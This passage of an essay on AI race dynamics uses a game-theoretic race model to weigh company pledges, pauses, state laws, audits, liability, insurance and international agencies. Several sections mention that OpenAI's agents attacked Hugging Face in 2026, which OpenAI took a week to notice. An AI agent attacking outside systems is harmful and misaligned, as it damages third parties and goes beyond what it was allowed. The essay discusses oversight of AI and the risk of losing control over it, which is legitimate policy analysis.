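| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. One of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before by edging ahead. Knowing where teams stand also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a leader that sees a rival close behind. Extra teams can reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely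 to be a strong team that has no need to take risks.

The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can use each other's safety research.

### What one careful team can achieve

Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions are enough to calculate what happens if one team insists on complete safety whatever its rival does, though their paper doesn't include this calculation. In the two-team race with a 50% risk, a rival that keeps its safety at 0.5 will win seven times out of eight, and the risk will fall only to 44%. But if the rival believes the careful team's promise, its best choice is to raise its safety to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to take as much risk. It then wins two-thirds of the time, and the risk falls to about 12%.

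This is a good argument for a special governance structure. Once the rival has become more careful, the team that made the promise could gain by breaking it and cutting corners. The rival therefore needs a reason to trust the promise, and directors or trustees who gain nothing from winning could provide one.

The argument is much weaker in a crowded race. With five teams, the other four still compete with each other, so making one team completely safe only reduces the risk from 80% to about 75%.

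### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI says in its Charter that if a like-minded, safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. OpenAI would agree the details case by case, but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise fits the model well. Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. If one of two teams joins the other, the remaining team has no rival and so no reason to cut safety. With five teams, one merger lowers the risk from 80% to 75%.

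But the companies that most need such a promise are the least likely to keep it. A company strongly hostile to a rival is unlikely to decide that the rival shares its values. OpenAI's founders started the company because they didn't want Google to win. OpenAI would also need to know how close the rival was to AGI, and in the model, teams that can see each other's progress take more risks than teams that know nothing.

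OpenAI's promise to step aside survived the 2025 restructuring, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm that it remained committed and to describe how it had prepared. Altman's newer list of principles, *Our principles* (2026), doesn't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Whether OpenAI would keep the promise could matter soon if Paul Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year.

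### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic hopes to change its rivals' behaviour by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving rivals a reason to copy them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

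If a published technique makes AI safer without slowing anyone down, it reduces the risk whoever wins. But Anthropic is also an extra competitor. In the model, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 75% to 80%, so Anthropic's example would have to lower the risk by at least that much to offset its entry. Amodei concedes a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate".

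In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI announced its own pilot with four organisations, including METR, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This looks like a race to the top, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and a White House accord had encouraged similar steps.

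In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Banks have supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. OpenAI's pilot includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help, but OpenAI can still end the pilot.

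Good practices had not spread far by December 2025. That month, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

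The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% but a company could have scored 75% by copying its peers. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. These scores measure written commitments, not conduct, and a young industry will do badly by aviation's standards. Still, if the race to the top were as strong as Amodei thinks, companies would have copied more of what their rivals had shown to be possible.

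### Slowing down together

Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards could result in "a world that is less safe". It now plans to pause only if its leaders judge that it is ahead in the race and that the danger is material.

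By September, Amodei had decided that developers had to slow down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common standards and speed limits in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that Anthropic thinks the other measures must apply to the whole industry.

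The model supports the case for an agreement. In the two-team race with a 50% risk, each team wins half the time and half of its wins end in disaster, so the race is worth 0.25 to each. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and the race would be worth 0.5 to each. But either could then gain by cutting its safety slightly, so somebody has to check that both keep the agreement. The model gives less support to the idea that a company can achieve nothing alone, because a company's promise can make a rival safer too, if the rival believes it.

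As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic could lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models. In that case, the 14-day waits would delay that loss by a total of 84 days (6 × 14).

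Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a bolder experiment in which one company would stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. This would limit the harm if the company had misjudged its rivals. Irving acknowledges that conditional promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they don't usually do.

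*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, replies that trailing companies would catch up with a leader that paused. Decker argues that companies need a lead to be able to take expensive precautions. The blogger Scott Alexander also wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) responds that this plan is functionally the same as a nationalist plan to dominate AI, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys".

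The model partly supports the leader's argument. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead allows more safety. But a real company might use its lead to move faster instead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

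Some signs suggest that an agreement is possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. If the people in the race increasingly share fears, they may feel less enmity than their commercial rivalry suggests.

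### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

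These laws apply to companies with ordinary boards as well as those with special ones. They mainly address catastrophic risk, and they turn some voluntary promises into duties with deadlines. But a reporting deadline achieves little until a company recognises an incident, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The fines are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York has the same limit for a first violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

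California's penalties may encourage companies to promise less, because they apply when a company violates its own framework. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI commits in its Preparedness Framework to working with outside parties on tests, but in the separate framework it wrote for the law, it says only that it "may" seek outside input. Legislators could fix this by setting minimum contents for every framework. The European Union already partly does this, since developers that sign its Code of Practice must submit frameworks that meet specified criteria.

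The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord adds most at Google, Meta and SpaceX, where no nonprofit or trust oversees the managers. But an auditor is a weak check if the company can choose, pay and replace it.

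In June 2026 a presidential order called for another voluntary arrangement, which would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Government testers don't depend on the company for their jobs, and they may know more about weapons than its directors do. But they would get the model after training and perhaps after months of internal use. Federal agencies also have little power to find out about earlier problems. Mehta notes that neither of the two agencies he considers for the job can require companies to report AI incidents.

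### Liability and insurance

Liability law applies to a company whatever its structure. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. He also thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Liability works for damage like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim and the culprit are known and the culprit can pay for the loss. It does little about misinformation or lost jobs, which victims can rarely trace to one company, or about harms too large for the company to pay for. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, so it could pay for $100 billion of damage but not $10 trillion.

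Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for some of the risk it creates before any harm occurs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law required cover for $100 billion of damage, and an insurer put the chance of a full loss at 0.1% a year. A fair premium would be $100 million a year. If independent tests convinced the insurer that the chance was half as large, the company would save $50 million a year. Even directors who cared only about shareholders would then have a reason to pay for tests. For damage beyond what insurers can cover, the company would still need a regulator or a board that took outsiders' losses into account.

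### An international agency or a public project

State laws and insurance don't constrain a rival in another country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could build up wider controls. At first, companies would notify their government before the largest training runs. Later, they might also need a regulator's approval. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor the national systems. Countries that didn't take part could not import the most advanced AI chips.

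Access to chips would be the incentive to join, and could be a strong one. Belfield notes that many steps in making such chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the plan assumes progress will keep depending mainly on computing power. Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If better methods can replace chips, controls on chips will restrain companies less.

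Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. In the race model, this would reduce the number of teams and the enmity among those that joined. It might not reduce enmity towards China, and it would concentrate power in the way OpenAI's founders feared. Belfield argues it could still be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or state. But building these institutions could take years or decades, which would be too slow if Christiano is right about the next three years.

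| Outside measure | Harms it suits best | What it adds to a company's own structure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Duties, deadlines and, in Illinois, audits | Small fines, and companies write their own frameworks |
| White House accord | The same | Auditors at companies without special boards | Voluntary |
| Federal access before release | Weapons and cyberattacks | Testers who don't work for the company | Misses dangers during training and internal use |
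| Liability | Traceable damage that the company can afford | Compensation for victims | Cannot deter harms that leave no working courts |
| Compulsory insurance | Larger damage that insurers can cover | A price for risk before the harm | Insurers' limited funds |
| International agency | Races between countries and secret training | Rules for foreign rivals | Needs agreement between governments |
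| Joint public project | Races between companies | Fewer competitors | Concentrates power |

None of these measures is designed to replace lost wages, for which taxes are better suited.

### Do special structures delay binding rules?

Special governance structures can provide oversight until laws do, because companies can adopt them sooner. Anthropic created its trust in 2023, while Illinois won't require independent audits until 2028. A board can also change a training plan without waiting for a legislature to understand it.

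The opposite view is that a company with a reassuring structure can persuade governments to leave it alone. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require rivals to run tests and audits that Anthropic already runs. He would rather regulators use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively.

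Anthropic's lobbying gives this criticism some force. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws and would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Public criticism seems to have changed Anthropic's position more than its trust is known to have done.

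Critics also suspect that established companies want safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but leaders who share it can still propose rules that favour their own companies. New York's revenue threshold is a better safeguard against this than sincerity, because it exempts small developers from the costs of complying.

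Special governance structures can coexist with binding rules, as long as lawmakers don't exempt a company for having a trust or a nonprofit, and require its board to show that it is effective in the same audits other companies' boards face.

### When the government overrules the company

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted mandatory testing of advanced models. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the June order officially creates no licensing requirement.

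The government quickly stopped the use of models that Anthropic had decided to release, and the company's trustees and public benefit charter could not keep them available. This is encouraging for anyone who fears a reckless release, because the government could do the same to a company whose owners care only about profit. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Unlike a company's board, a state can restrain every company in a race at once.

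Officials could also abuse this power by withdrawing a safe model to punish its developer, or by sparing a dangerous one whose developer they liked. A few months earlier, the government had cut Anthropic off in the dispute over the Pentagon's terms, and a district court later called this retaliation. Outsiders would find such abuse hard to detect. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

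The bill that Anthropic circulated would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That would restrain a vindictive official, but proof of an imminent catastrophe might come too late to prevent it. One compromise would let the government stop a model immediately, but the order would expire after two weeks unless a judge reviewed the evidence and extended it. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so under this rule the government would have had to justify it to a judge.
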